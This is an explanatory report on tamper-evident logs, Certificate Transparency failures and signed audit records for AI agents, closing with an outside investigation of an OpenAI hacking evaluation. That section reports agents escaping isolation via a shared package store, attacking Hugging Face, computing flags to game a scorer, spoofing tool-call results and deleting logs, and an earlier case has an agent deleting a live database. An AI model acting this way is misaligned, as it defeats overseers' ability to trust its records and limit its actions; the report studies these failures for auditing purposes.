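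A consistency proof shows that a longer log contains the shorter one unchanged. Suppose a witness stored the root when the log had six entries. In the form that Certificate Transparency uses, that root was H(N1-4 || N5-6). Now the log has eight entries, and the keeper supplies N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8:

```
old root  = H( N1-4 || N5-6 )
new root  = H( N1-4 || H( N5-6 || N7-8 ) )
```

If both lines match, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the keeper had edited entry 2 between the two versions, N1-4 would have changed, and no single value of N1-4 could produce both roots.

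Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core. It reached 10,500 when they moved the digital signatures to other hardware, so signing had taken most of the processing time. They also developed a version that lets a keeper delete old entries by an agreed rule and prove that nothing else was deleted. The shop could use this when a retention period ends, since an ordinary deletion would look like tampering.

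Tamper-evident logs don't work without auditors. If the log's keeper knows that nobody will ever check a certain entry, it can change that entry without being caught. Crosby and Wallach therefore require at least one honest auditor, and they want everyone who adds an entry to immediately send auditors the signed root they receive in return.

### What Certificate Transparency logs

Certificate Transparency has applied these proofs in public for over a decade. When a browser opens a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a public key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files, and a browser accepts them from any authority on its list. One careless or hacked authority can therefore issue a certificate for someone else's site without the owner knowing. The encyclopedia article *Certificate Transparency* traces the project to 2011,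 when attackers compromised the authority DigiNotar and malicious certificates appeared under its name.

SSLMate, a company that monitors certificates, describes a case at another authority, WoSign. A man who administered only med.ucf.edu received a certificate for the university's main site, then got two for GitHub to demonstrate the flaw. WoSign heard about the GitHub certificates but didn't find the university's or report the incident to browser makers. Its annual audit left the incident out, and the public learned of it a year later. An agent's operator who holds the only log is in much the same position as WoSign was.

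With Certificate Transparency, a certificate authority submits each certificate to several public logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to include the certificate. It also regularly signs a tree head, which contains the number of entries and the root hash. Chrome accepts a public certificate only with receipts from at least two logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. The logs must have at least two different operators. Monitors download the logs and alert site owners to certificates they never ordered.

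### Two histories from one log

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, showing the victims of an attack one that contains a fraudulent certificate and monitors one without it. Every inclusion proof would verify against its own tree, because each tree is internally consistent.

Comparing the tree heads exposes the deception. Two signed heads with the same size and different roots prove misconduct, as do two heads that no consistency proof can connect, and the log's operator can't deny having signed them. But readers have to exchange the heads they saw, a practice researchers call gossip. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) still describes Certificate Transparency as vulnerable to such "split-world attacks".

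Witnesses routinely compare a log's tree heads. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness stores the last tree head it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking the consistency proof between them. A reader then accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of witness signatures that readers require on a tree head determines how many witnesses would have to cheat for two conflicting heads to be accepted. With 15 witnesses and a requirement of 8, the two heads need 16 signatures between them, so at least one witness must have signed both. If readers require 11, the heads need 22 signatures, so at least 7 witnesses must have signed both. In general, the minimum is 2*q* − *m* for *m* witnesses and a requirement of *q*.

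The formula assumes that witnesses are independent. A Transparency.dev article reports that trusted custodians hold 15 small hardware devices, but a single team, TrustFabric, operates the network, and the article calls for more independent organisations. Three logs under one administrator have the same problem. Most of the logs that the network first covered were for software, not certificates.

### Logs that failed

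On 28 February 2017 Andrew Ayer, SSLMate's founder, noticed that a log run by the company Venafi had signed two tree heads, for 90,161 and 90,167 entries, that no consistency proof could connect. The certificate at one position had also changed since he last recorded it. Ayer posted both heads to a public mailing list in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017). Venafi explained there that Amazon's storage service had failed that evening, so the log's backups stopped at 17:36 while the log kept growing. When the log's server restarted, it restored the old backup and signed a tree head that contradicted one from 18:42. The false head was public for about two minutes and reached nine monitors.

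Venafi said that no certificate had been lost. Ben Laurie of Google argued on the list that if Venafi could show this, the log could stay in use because it would have met the purpose of the system. Ayer disagreed, writing that a log can't take back a signature, so every program that encountered the false head would raise an alarm forever. He later counted the case among the fatal failures.

In June 2021, a single wrong bit corrupted DigiCert's Certificate Transparency log Yeti 2022. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) describes how his monitor computed a root hash for the log that didn't match the signed one. He traced the fault to entry 65,562,066 and tried flipping each bit of its hash until one version fitted the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed the bit before the log signed the tree head. The operator couldn't repair the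 log, because that would have meant finding a certificate that matched the wrong hash. Browsers retired the log, but websites were unaffected because their certificates also had receipts from other logs.

Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, lists 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 were fatal. He attributes most to storage problems and to logs that accept certificates faster than they can add them to the tree. One was a security breach, and he lists none in which an operator deliberately rewrote history. The checks may deter cheating, or a careful cheat may have gone undetected. An investigator who finds a broken proof in an agent's log should consider a bad backup before assuming that someone tampered with it.

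In six of the fatal failures, the log had issued a receipt for a certificate but never added it. Browsers can detect this by checking whether the certificates they encounter are in the logs. In March 2025, such checks led Chrome's team to ask that two overloaded DigiCert logs stop accepting certificates (see the thread that begins with Blevins, 2025, *DigiCert working to address log issues*). Ayer recommends that a log send a receipt only after it has signed and stored a tree head that covers the entry. The same rule would suit an agent's log server, because otherwise confirmation that the server received an entry is weak evidence that the entry survived.

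### The redesign of 2025 and 2026

The original standard dates from 2013 and lets a log operator wait, usually up to 24 hours, before adding a certificate it has promised to include. These logs also keep their entries in large databases. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that runs its own logs, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) puts the yearly cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's logs at nearly a million dollars.

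The newer design, which Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023, stores the tree as plain files called tiles, each with 256 hashes or certificates. A finished tile never changes, so any file server can deliver it and readers can compute the proofs themselves. The log also delays the receipt briefly, until it has placed the submitted certificate in the tree.

Chrome began to accept static-ct-api logs in March 2025. DeBlasio (2025) announced in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that these logs must add certificates within a minute and that, at first, every certificate would also need a receipt from an old-style log. Chrome's current policy no longer requires that receipt. Let's Encrypt scheduled its old logs to shut down on 28 February 2026.

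According to DigiCert, Chrome's rules also required certificate authorities to log all their public website certificates, including those for testing, by 15 June 2026. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, would build logging into the certificate itself, so it would no longer be a separate step.

### What protection costs on a busy machine

A certificate log can hold a submission briefly while it updates its tree, but an operating system can't pause that long for every program start and file change. Ordinary audit software therefore queues events and writes them to disk later, so an intruder who gains full control quickly enough can alter them before they are written.

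*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, which closes this window by computing a keyed hash inside the Linux kernel as each event happens, then immediately replacing the key. This again provides forward integrity, and each processor core has its own key so that the cores don't wait for each other. Nitro also occasionally saves its running tag. It encrypts the saved tag because an intruder who could read old tags, as is possible in an earlier system, could delete the latest entries and put back the tag that matched the shortened log.

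Nitro then holds the tagged events in memory. It moves them from each core's buffer to a shared buffer every 200 milliseconds, and from there towards the disk every second. A power failure could presumably destroy a little over a second of entries.

The researchers measured extra processor time and lost log data. QuickLog2, the fastest earlier tamper-evident system they could test, added between 15.9% and 895.1% to the processor time of the programs it recorded. They report that Nitro improved on existing systems by 10 to 25 times in stress tests and by 2 to 10 times with ordinary software such as Firefox. The settings they chose kept Nitro's average overhead in the stress tests below 32%, which is still a lot for a server that is busy all day.

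The differences in lost data matter more for evidence. These are the shares that each system lost in three of the seven stress tests:

| System | Tamper-evident | Mail server simulation | Heavy reading and writing | Compiling the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 93.9% | 98.0% | 30.9% |
| eAudit | No | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0% |
| eAudit with Nitro's keyed hashes added | Yes | 35.7% | 52.1% | 9.8% |
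| Nitro | Yes | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0% |

The third row shows that data loss depends on the logger's design as well as the cryptography. A logger that wasn't designed for the same keyed hashes lost up to half its data when they were added. The tests deliberately overloaded the machines, so the shop would normally lose far less with any of these systems. But even a 2.2% loss is 22,000 out of a million events, and an investigator can't assume that the missing ones were unimportant.

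A second version, Nitro-R, discards repeated events before it computes the keyed hashes. It removed 88% of the entries in the stress tests and half in ordinary use. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues recommend the full version for banks, governments and others who need the most complete record. With Nitro-R, a successful check covers only the entries that the filter kept.

### False entries in a sound log

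A certificate log will accept a certificate that an authority issued to the wrong person, and every proof about that certificate will verify. Publishing it still helps because the site's owner knows which certificates they ordered and can recognise one they didn't.

An agent's log may have no such reader. The hash chain that Dai and colleagues added to aider's record passed verification even when the harness had written false entries. Keys that change over time, Merkle trees and witnesses wouldn't have exposed those entries either, because none of these methods checks whether an entry is true. They can show that the harness wrote an entry before the witnesses signed and that nobody has changed it since. Checking whether the entry is true takes an independent record, such as CloudTrail's.

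## Signed action records designed for AI agents

Four projects from 2026 apply hash chains to the records of AI systems. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built and tested a recorder that publishes its hashes on a blockchain (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026). Sharif proposes a common format for agent logs (*Agent Audit Trail*, 2026). The developer Brian Kuan wrote *halo-record*, a small open-source package that records an agent's actions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian designed a log of how an organisation chose, changed and approved its model (*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, 2026).

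People often call such logs signed records, but none of the four designs requires a signature on every entry:

| | Agent Flight Recorder | Agent Audit Trail | halo-record | LLM audit trails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Each action, with approvals, effects and sources | Each action's type, outcome and timing, with hashed content | Tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals | Training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and approvals |
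| Who signs | The recorder, once per batch | Optionally the agent or a separate recorder | Nobody | Optional in the design, nobody in the released software |
| Outside anchor | Public blockchain | Optional timestamping service | Optional witness | Optional timestamping or transparency service |
| Assumed adversary | An intruder on the agent's machine, or an operator with a reason to rewrite the log | Anyone who alters, inserts or replays records | An operator who edits or deletes its own log | Anyone who changes stored entries |
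| Evidence offered | Experiments, mostly on synthetic data | Timing figures without a described test | A demonstration | Working software and two invented cases |

### What goes into each entry

The Flight Recorder stores eight fields for every action. For step 14, in which the shop's agent deleted the live database, they might read:

```
intent:        delete_database, name = orders-live
policy check:  rule "destructive commands", version 7: allow
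approval:      none
execution:     delete orders-live, skip final copy
effects:       "deleting"
context:       database list and documentation page (hashes),
               environment = production
code:          agent and tool versions (hashes)
delegation:    none
```

An entry like this would answer most of the shop's questions about authority. The "intent" field contains only the tool call that the model proposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the chain of thought because it varies between models, raises privacy problems and may fall under a provider's ban on logging, so the shop would still need the transcript to find the sentence about a leftover test database. Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend that the approval field carry the approver's own signature, since otherwise it is only text that the software filled in.

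Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent, its version, the session, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. It sorts actions into seven types: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation to another agent, escalation to a person, error, and lifecycle events such as the start of a session. The format does not allow raw inputs or outputs, so the entry for step 14 would contain a hash of the tool's arguments instead of the name orders-live. An investigator could hash the arguments once with orders-live and once with orders-test and see which result matches. Anyone else who obtained the log could also test guesses this way, as they could with a hashed phone number.

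The August 2026 version also requires the recorder to mark each record as written before, during or after the action. Developers who had used the first version pointed out that a log written entirely afterwards could comply with it without showing that any check had preceded the action. But the new field is self-reported. A timestamp from an outside service would support it if an independent log also gave the time of the action. For example, if the service stamped the authorisation at 14:32:06 and CloudTrail recorded the deletion at 14:32:08, the authorisation probably came first.

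Halo-record writes each action as one line containing hashed arguments and a redacted summary. The redaction looks for common formats of secrets and personal data, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, so it could miss a customer number in an unusual format.

Ojewale and colleagues' log would record a different kind of event, such as the end of a training run, a change of settings, an approval, or a waiver that suspends a normal safeguard for a limited time. In one of their invented cases, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank needs to know which model version was running, with which instructions, and who had approved it. At the shop, the log might show that a manager had let the agent delete databases under a waiver that expired in August, but it wouldn't show which database the agent named in September. Ojewale and colleagues also warn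 that the log establishes the order of events but doesn't establish that one caused another.

### An Internet-Draft is not a standard

Sharif's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless somebody updates or replaces it. The IETF's status page lists the first version, from March 2026, as an individual draft with no publication stream. The second version, dated 19 August 2026, gives its intended status as "Standards Track", which is the author's aim, not an IETF decision. A supplier that advertises compliance with the format is therefore claiming to follow one person's proposal.

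The draft claims to meet record-keeping requirements in the EU AI Act, rules for payment card data, and several auditing and management standards. This mapping is Sharif's own reading and contains mistakes. One passage attributes the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs to Article 12(1), while a checklist attributes it to Article 12(3). The draft also says that the logging duty for high-risk systems took effect in August 2026, although the EU had postponed it in July.

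### From a tool call to the blockchain

An operator who holds the only copy of a hash chain can rebuild it. The Flight Recorder counters this by publishing a value for each batch of records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can change a settled entry. The process has five steps:

1. The recorder intercepts the tool call, fills in the eight fields and encodes them in a fixed binary format, so that the same content always gives the same hash.
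2. It encrypts the full content and stores it separately. The log receives a short record with the content's hash, a sequence number, the time, the tool's name and the hash of the previous record.
3. After a set number of records, for example 100, it closes the batch and builds a Merkle tree over it. It then joins the tree's root M to the value R that it published for the previous batch, and hashes the two together.
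4. It signs a transaction containing the new value and sends it to a small program on the blockchain. The program stores the value with a link to the previous one, the sender's address, the batch number and the time.
5. An auditor who receives a record and its proof recomputes the published value and compares it with the one on the blockchain.

The calculation in the third step, for batch *t*, is:

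```
R(t) = H( M(t) || R(t-1) )
```

If somebody removes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the remaining records. Each published value is 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the content. To let an auditor read one action, the operator hands over a key that decrypts only that action. A court that obtained the key for a whole batch could decrypt everything in it.

An auditor must know in advance which blockchain address belongs to the shop's recorder. Otherwise the shop could keep two histories under two addresses and present the more flattering one. The blockchain doesn't store the content, so the shop could still lose it or refuse to hand it over.

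Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only for parties who never agreed on whom to trust, such as two companies whose agents dealt with each other before a dispute. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If two companies have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. The shop and its cloud provider have a contract, so they could name a timestamping service in it.

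### Overhead, cost and detection

Only the Flight Recorder comes with experiments that a reader can assess. The researchers generated synthetic tool calls and logged 10,000 of them in each of 30 runs on one computer. The median event took 47.6 microseconds with the full recorder and 20.3 with a plain log. The paper gives the added time as about 48 microseconds, but the difference between the two medians is about 27. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder closed a batch and signed a transaction. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. In a smaller check on 38 real events from SWE-agent, the recorder added about 14 microseconds.

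To estimate the cost, the researchers sent 100 transactions to a test network, measured the computing work that each required, and converted it into dollars at assumed prices. These are their figures for 100,000 events, or about 28 hours at one event per second:

| Events per batch | Time to fill a batch | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
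| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An intruder can rewrite any records that the recorder hasn't published yet, so smaller batches give better protection. On the cheaper network, a company could reduce the time records stay unpublished to ten seconds for about $23.

The researchers then altered the log at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those at the last entry, which has no successor to contain its hash. Adding Merkle trees raised this to 100%. The researchers detected a forked log, in which two valid histories share the same beginning, only when they compared it with the values on the blockchain. Untouched logs raised no false alarms.

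These results are weaker than they look. The simulated attacker evidently didn't rebuild the later hashes, because correctly rebuilding them would have defeated a hash chain used alone at every position. The test log held 10,000 events in batches of 100, so every batch was full and the test apparently included no events still waiting for publication. For published batches, the detection rate follows from the mathematics, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements it correctly.

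The structured fields may help an ordinary investigation more than the cryptography. When the researchers searched a plain log for the safety check on a destructive command, they got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A query on the Flight Recorder's policy field returned only the correct match. The researchers had planted the failures and written the queries themselves, and a mature logging product would probably have done better than the plain log.

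The other three proposals offer much less evidence. Sharif reports that producing a signed record takes about 2 milliseconds and getting an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200, but does not describe how these times were measured. Ojewale and colleagues expect modest overhead but report no measurements. In Kuan's demonstration, users can delete a line from a log and see the report flag the deletion.

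### Actions that never reach the log

The Flight Recorder is not designed to guarantee a complete record. If the shop's agent had started a script that deleted the database over its own connection, the recorder would not have logged the deletion. Someone can also suppress a single event before its batch closes without leaving a trace in the log. Once an intruder controls the machine, new entries may be false. If the blockchain is unreachable, or the operator deliberately delays publication, the agent keeps working while the unprotected period grows.

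According to the halo-record project's own page, an operator can delete "the bad day" and rebuild the chain. The project's remedy is an outside witness, which is meant to prove completeness but can't detect actions that were never recorded or entries removed before its first count. If the witness counted 500 records on Monday and the file holds 480 on Tuesday, at least 20 have disappeared. But if the recorder never wrote an entry for the deletion of orders-live, the witness's count and the file still agree.

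Kuan has a commercial interest in persuading customers that they need an outside witness, because he intends to fund the project by running a hosted one, according to Help Net Security. His argument is still sound, and the protocol lets anyone run a witness. But a witness that depends on fees from software vendors has some incentive to please them, so customers have reason to ask who pays it. Kuan told Help Net Security that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

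Ojewale and colleagues also overstate what their hash chain can do when they write that replaying it can confirm that nobody has truncated the log. Their released software keeps the chain in a local file without a witness, so replaying the chain can't reveal that somebody removed the most recent entries.

### Where the recorder should sit

Whether a signed entry matches what happened depends on what the recorder could observe.

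Kuan's package wraps the agent program, and Ojewale and colleagues attach their recorder to the software that trains or serves the model. A recorder in either position can capture a great deal, including the model's reasons if the harness passes them on, but it depends on the harness for accurate information. If a fault makes the harness report the wrong database name, the recorder will hash and sign that name, and every later check will pass, as happened with the false records in aider.

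A recorder at a gateway between the harness and the cloud account would capture the command actually sent, including orders-live, and the reply. It wouldn't capture the model's reasoning unless the model's traffic also passed through it, and it would miss commands that ran entirely inside the agent's container. It also works only if the agent has no other route to the account. The shop could keep the cloud credential in the gateway, so a script on the agent's machine couldn't reach the database without passing through the recorder.

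Sharif recommends a separate recorder for any agent whose identity an outside authority has certified, and argues that such a recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. This may be true of the software, but the company that runs the agent often runs the gateway too. The draft is also unclear about which key a separate recorder should sign with. It requires the recorder's own key, but its section on false entries accepts only signatures made with the agent's key. Software that followed that section would reject the separate recorder's records, which are the more independent evidence.

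*AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another Internet-Draft, avoids this conflict by having the platform that operates the log sign every entry. The agent never holds the key, so it can't forge its own record. The platform can still forge entries, so customers gain little if the shop operates the platform itself.

The shop would do best with two recorders under different administrators, one in the harness to record the agent's reasons and one at the gateway to record its commands. Software could then compare the two records entry by entry, as Dai and colleagues did with their outside ledger. This would have revealed a mismatch in the database's name within minutes, though it wouldn't have stopped the deletion by itself.

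### Receipts from the service that was called

The cloud provider is better placed than the shop to state what it did to the database. It could return a signed receipt with every reply:

```
service:      example cloud database
request:      delete orders-live, skip final copy
credential:   repair-agent
run:          repair-payments-0412 (supplied by the caller)
result:       accepted, 2026-09-14 14:32:08 UTC
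receipt no.:  88,214 for this account
signature:    [made with the provider's key]
```

The shop couldn't alter this receipt without invalidating the signature. It could throw the receipt away, but that would leave a gap in the numbering between 88,213 and 88,215. Without the numbers, the shop could show an investigator only the receipts that suited it.

Receipts of this kind are rare for agents' actions. The Internet-Draft "evidence.* family" (2026) lists three kinds of evidence that exist after an agent acts: operators' logs, platforms' audit chains, and settlement receipts, which cover only payments. CloudTrail comes close, since AWS writes the entries and signs an hourly digest of them, but it covers only AWS and doesn't give the caller a signed receipt for each call.

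Signing would be fairly quick. Sharif puts it at one to two milliseconds per record, though a service that answers thousands of requests a second would need extra processors or special hardware, as Crosby and Wallach found with their log. Coordination is probably the larger obstacle, because every service an agent calls would have to adopt a common format, protect a signing key and keep its old public keys available for as long as a dispute might last. Providers may also hesitate to sign records that customers could use against them.

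A receipt proves less about the agent than about the service. The provider can identify the credential but not the run using it, so the run's name in the example is only what the caller supplied. An intruder with the credential would receive equally valid receipts. "Accepted" doesn't mean the deletion has finished, so the shop should ask for another receipt when it does.

### Attesting the recorder with hardware

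Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is designed to keep out even the machine's administrator. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the program it loaded. An outsider can compare this hash with the hash of a published version of the program to check which program was running, without relying on the operator's claim.

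Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the tool gateway in such an environment, so that an investigator could check that the shop had run the published recorder and not a copy that skipped deletions. They leave this for future work and name two remaining risks: a stolen attestation key and channels outside the protected area. *Agent Auditing Architecture*, an Internet-Draft from May 2026, also allows audit records to reference attestations.

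Neither document gives a figure for the cost. The shop would need suitable processors and would have to trust their manufacturer. Somebody would have to publish the recorder's code and show that it produces the attested program. Every update would change the hash, so investigators would need a list of approved versions and the dates each was in use. For a company that restarts and updates its gateway every week, this upkeep could well cost more than the hardware.

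Attestation also confirms only that a known program ran. If a bug makes that program record the wrong database name, the attestation will still be valid. And if the agent found a second cloud credential in a configuration file, it could delete the database without going through the attested gateway.

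## The OpenAI evaluation in which agents falsified their transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI put false entries into their own transcripts during a test of hacking skills. Three outside researchers later examined the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found and how far they trust it.

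The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a target program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. By accident, an estimated 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages and used it to communicate. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

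### A check that OpenAI never ran

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. They held back from submitting them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag without breaking in. Some agents therefore tried to make their transcripts show a legitimate capture. Agents whose transcripts already showed the computed flag, which they called "poisoned" agents, also wanted to remove that evidence.

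OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, and an agent could have passed by submitting the computed flag. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts always concerned this imagined scorer and never a human reader.

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The investigators expect this figure is too low, because the model that classified the transcripts seems to have applied a narrow definition. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%.

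### False entries in unedited files

A spoofed tool call is one whose entry in the transcript doesn't match what was executed. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain one or more. In one of them, the agent appears to run a command that should print the word REAL, but the recorded result is SPOOFTEST. All the cases the investigators noticed were small tests like this one and easy to spot. They found no agent that spoofed many calls or used the method for a further goal.

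In these cases, the transcript entries were false when written and were not altered afterward. A hash chain or write-once storage would have preserved them, including the word SPOOFTEST, unchanged.

The method had two limits that help an investigator. An agent had to take preparatory steps that its transcript recorded, and it could see only output that the transcript also recorded. An investigator who finds the preparatory steps can treat later tool calls as doubtful and look for another record of what ran.

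The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the automated search that produced it missed several cases the investigators already knew about. A sufficiently ambitious forgery might also leave no sign in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues doubt that this happened, because they would expect to see some attempts more serious than the small tests but short of a perfect forgery. The argument is reasonable but assumes that agents would have progressed in visible stages. The investigators also did not search the message board thoroughly for claims of a perfect forgery.

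An agent couldn't use spoofing to remove a flag already in its transcript. Many poisoned agents tried to edit or delete log files in their own containers, but this didn't change the transcripts the investigators read, because a separate mechanism wrote those. Several agents seem to have understood this, including one that described the log it could edit as "Not source of truth".

The investigators found no agent that had changed an earlier entry in the actual transcript by 13 July, when the period they studied ended, but they couldn't rule it out. OpenAI reported that agents compromised more of its infrastructure after that date, which may have given them new opportunities to do so.

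### What gave the false entries away

The agents did little to disguise their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. A search found no evidence that agents planned to manipulate their own reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may never have learned to worry about a scorer reading their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to train its models on them. The agents may also have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

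After the false result SPOOFTEST appeared in the transcript, the agent noted in its reasoning that the spoof had worked and that the real output was missing. An investigator with only the tool calls and their results would have seen an odd output and might have taken it for a fault.

The message board provided a second account of what the agents did. Agents that developed a spoofing method announced it there, and nearly a hundred others repeated their work. The agents making these announcements had some reason to be accurate, since other agents acted on them. The board was also outside the agents' containers, so it kept messages that individual transcripts had lost.

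Neither source would necessarily expose a more careful agent. These agents were open about tampering, apparently because they didn't expect anyone to hold their reasoning against them. Models left a lot out of their reasoning in the tests with planted hints, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention spoofing is only weak evidence that the tool calls are genuine.

Anyone could post on the board under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign important messages digitally, and by the end of that day 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, and at least once an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators could trace messages back to the transcripts of the agents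 that wrote them, and they found that a name usually referred to the same agent.

### From 80 transcripts to about 1,300

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, in three visits. The records they received changed considerably between the first visit and the last:

| Visit | Records | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries | Too little time and too much doubt about the data for confident conclusions |
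| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full set of entries | The transcripts turned out to cover only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | A further 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had | Nearly complete data, and the first discovery of spoofed tool calls |

The final dataset held about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, with the models' raw reasoning included. Most of the 1.2 million board entries were fragments of about 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were individual messages. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

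OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion, but this search missed most of the relevant ones. When the investigators picked out 15 messages about the attack, they could find the writers of only three in this set. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced 25%. For the third visit, it searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the period that contained the board's address. That rule is cruder, but an outsider can understand it and see what it would miss.

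### Tracing 100 messages

To measure how complete the final set was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out file fragments. For each one, an AI model searched the transcripts for the agent that had written it and for the exact tool call:

- For 93 messages, it found both the agent and the tool call.
- For six, it found the agent, or an agent whose script had probably sent the message, but not the action itself.
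- For one, it found neither.

From this, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. They estimate that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the board's activity, because many transcripts have gaps.

The sample is small but supports the first figure fairly well. If 5% of messages had come from agents outside the dataset, a random sample of 100 would contain at most one such message only about 4% of the time. The second figure is less certain because, with 93 successes out of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

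The check also starts from messages that were still on the board, so it can't detect agents that never posted there or messages that were deleted. Some agents communicated in other places, including an outside file-sharing service, though scans of the transcripts suggest that this was a small minority of the traffic. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. However, agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the board by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the 20th. Agents could have deleted messages before the copy was made, so the investigators consider a significant alteration unlikely but possible.

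### Missing times and lost activity

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it couldn't reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the real time, for example from a command that prints the date or from a web server's reply. They estimated the times in between by counting the transcript's messages:

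```
time(k) = t1 + (k - k1) / (k2 - k1) × (t2 - t1)
```

Here k is the position of the message whose time is being estimated, and k1 and k2 are the positions of the nearest messages with known times, t1 and t2. Suppose message 200 shows 10:00 and message 240 shows 10:20. Message 210 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 10:05. The method assumes that every message took the same amount of time. If message 201 had started a command that ran for 15 minutes, message 210 would have come after 10:15.

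To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the others. Of about 139,000 estimates, half were within about 12 seconds of the known time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and the long stretches without any are harder to check. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. Among these, the times that agents had seen were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates in between to within a few minutes.

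This is accurate enough to follow the events of a day, but not always to establish which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have spoofed a tool call before the one whose method spread on the board, but Wijk and colleagues note that their timestamps may be wrong. Another apparent case of tampering was dated earlier than the board itself, and they attribute this to a misplaced transcript, a bad estimate or a false detection. None of this work would have been necessary if OpenAI's harness had stored a time with every entry, as the online shop's does.

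Activity was also missing from the transcripts because containers sometimes reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and removed the record of its recent activity, but its messages stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one agent during a period lost in this way. In its later reasoning, the agent remarked on messages it had written but didn't remember sending.

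The investigators estimate that resets removed 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. They calculated a loss of 7.5% of running time, but consider this too high as a measure of activity, for reasons that OpenAI redacted. Other transcripts seem to end too early. Three of the sampled messages appeared between half an hour and three and a half hours after the last entry in the matching transcript.

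### Reading transcripts with a model that took part

The three investigators couldn't read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. It searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, rated what it found and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then checked selected passages themselves, but had to take much of the rest on trust.

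The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its first search for deception, in the smaller dataset, missed the spoofed tool calls. The investigators found examples only in follow-up work during the third visit, and then ran a dedicated search for tampering. The best AI reader in the experiment by Dai and colleagues had similar trouble.

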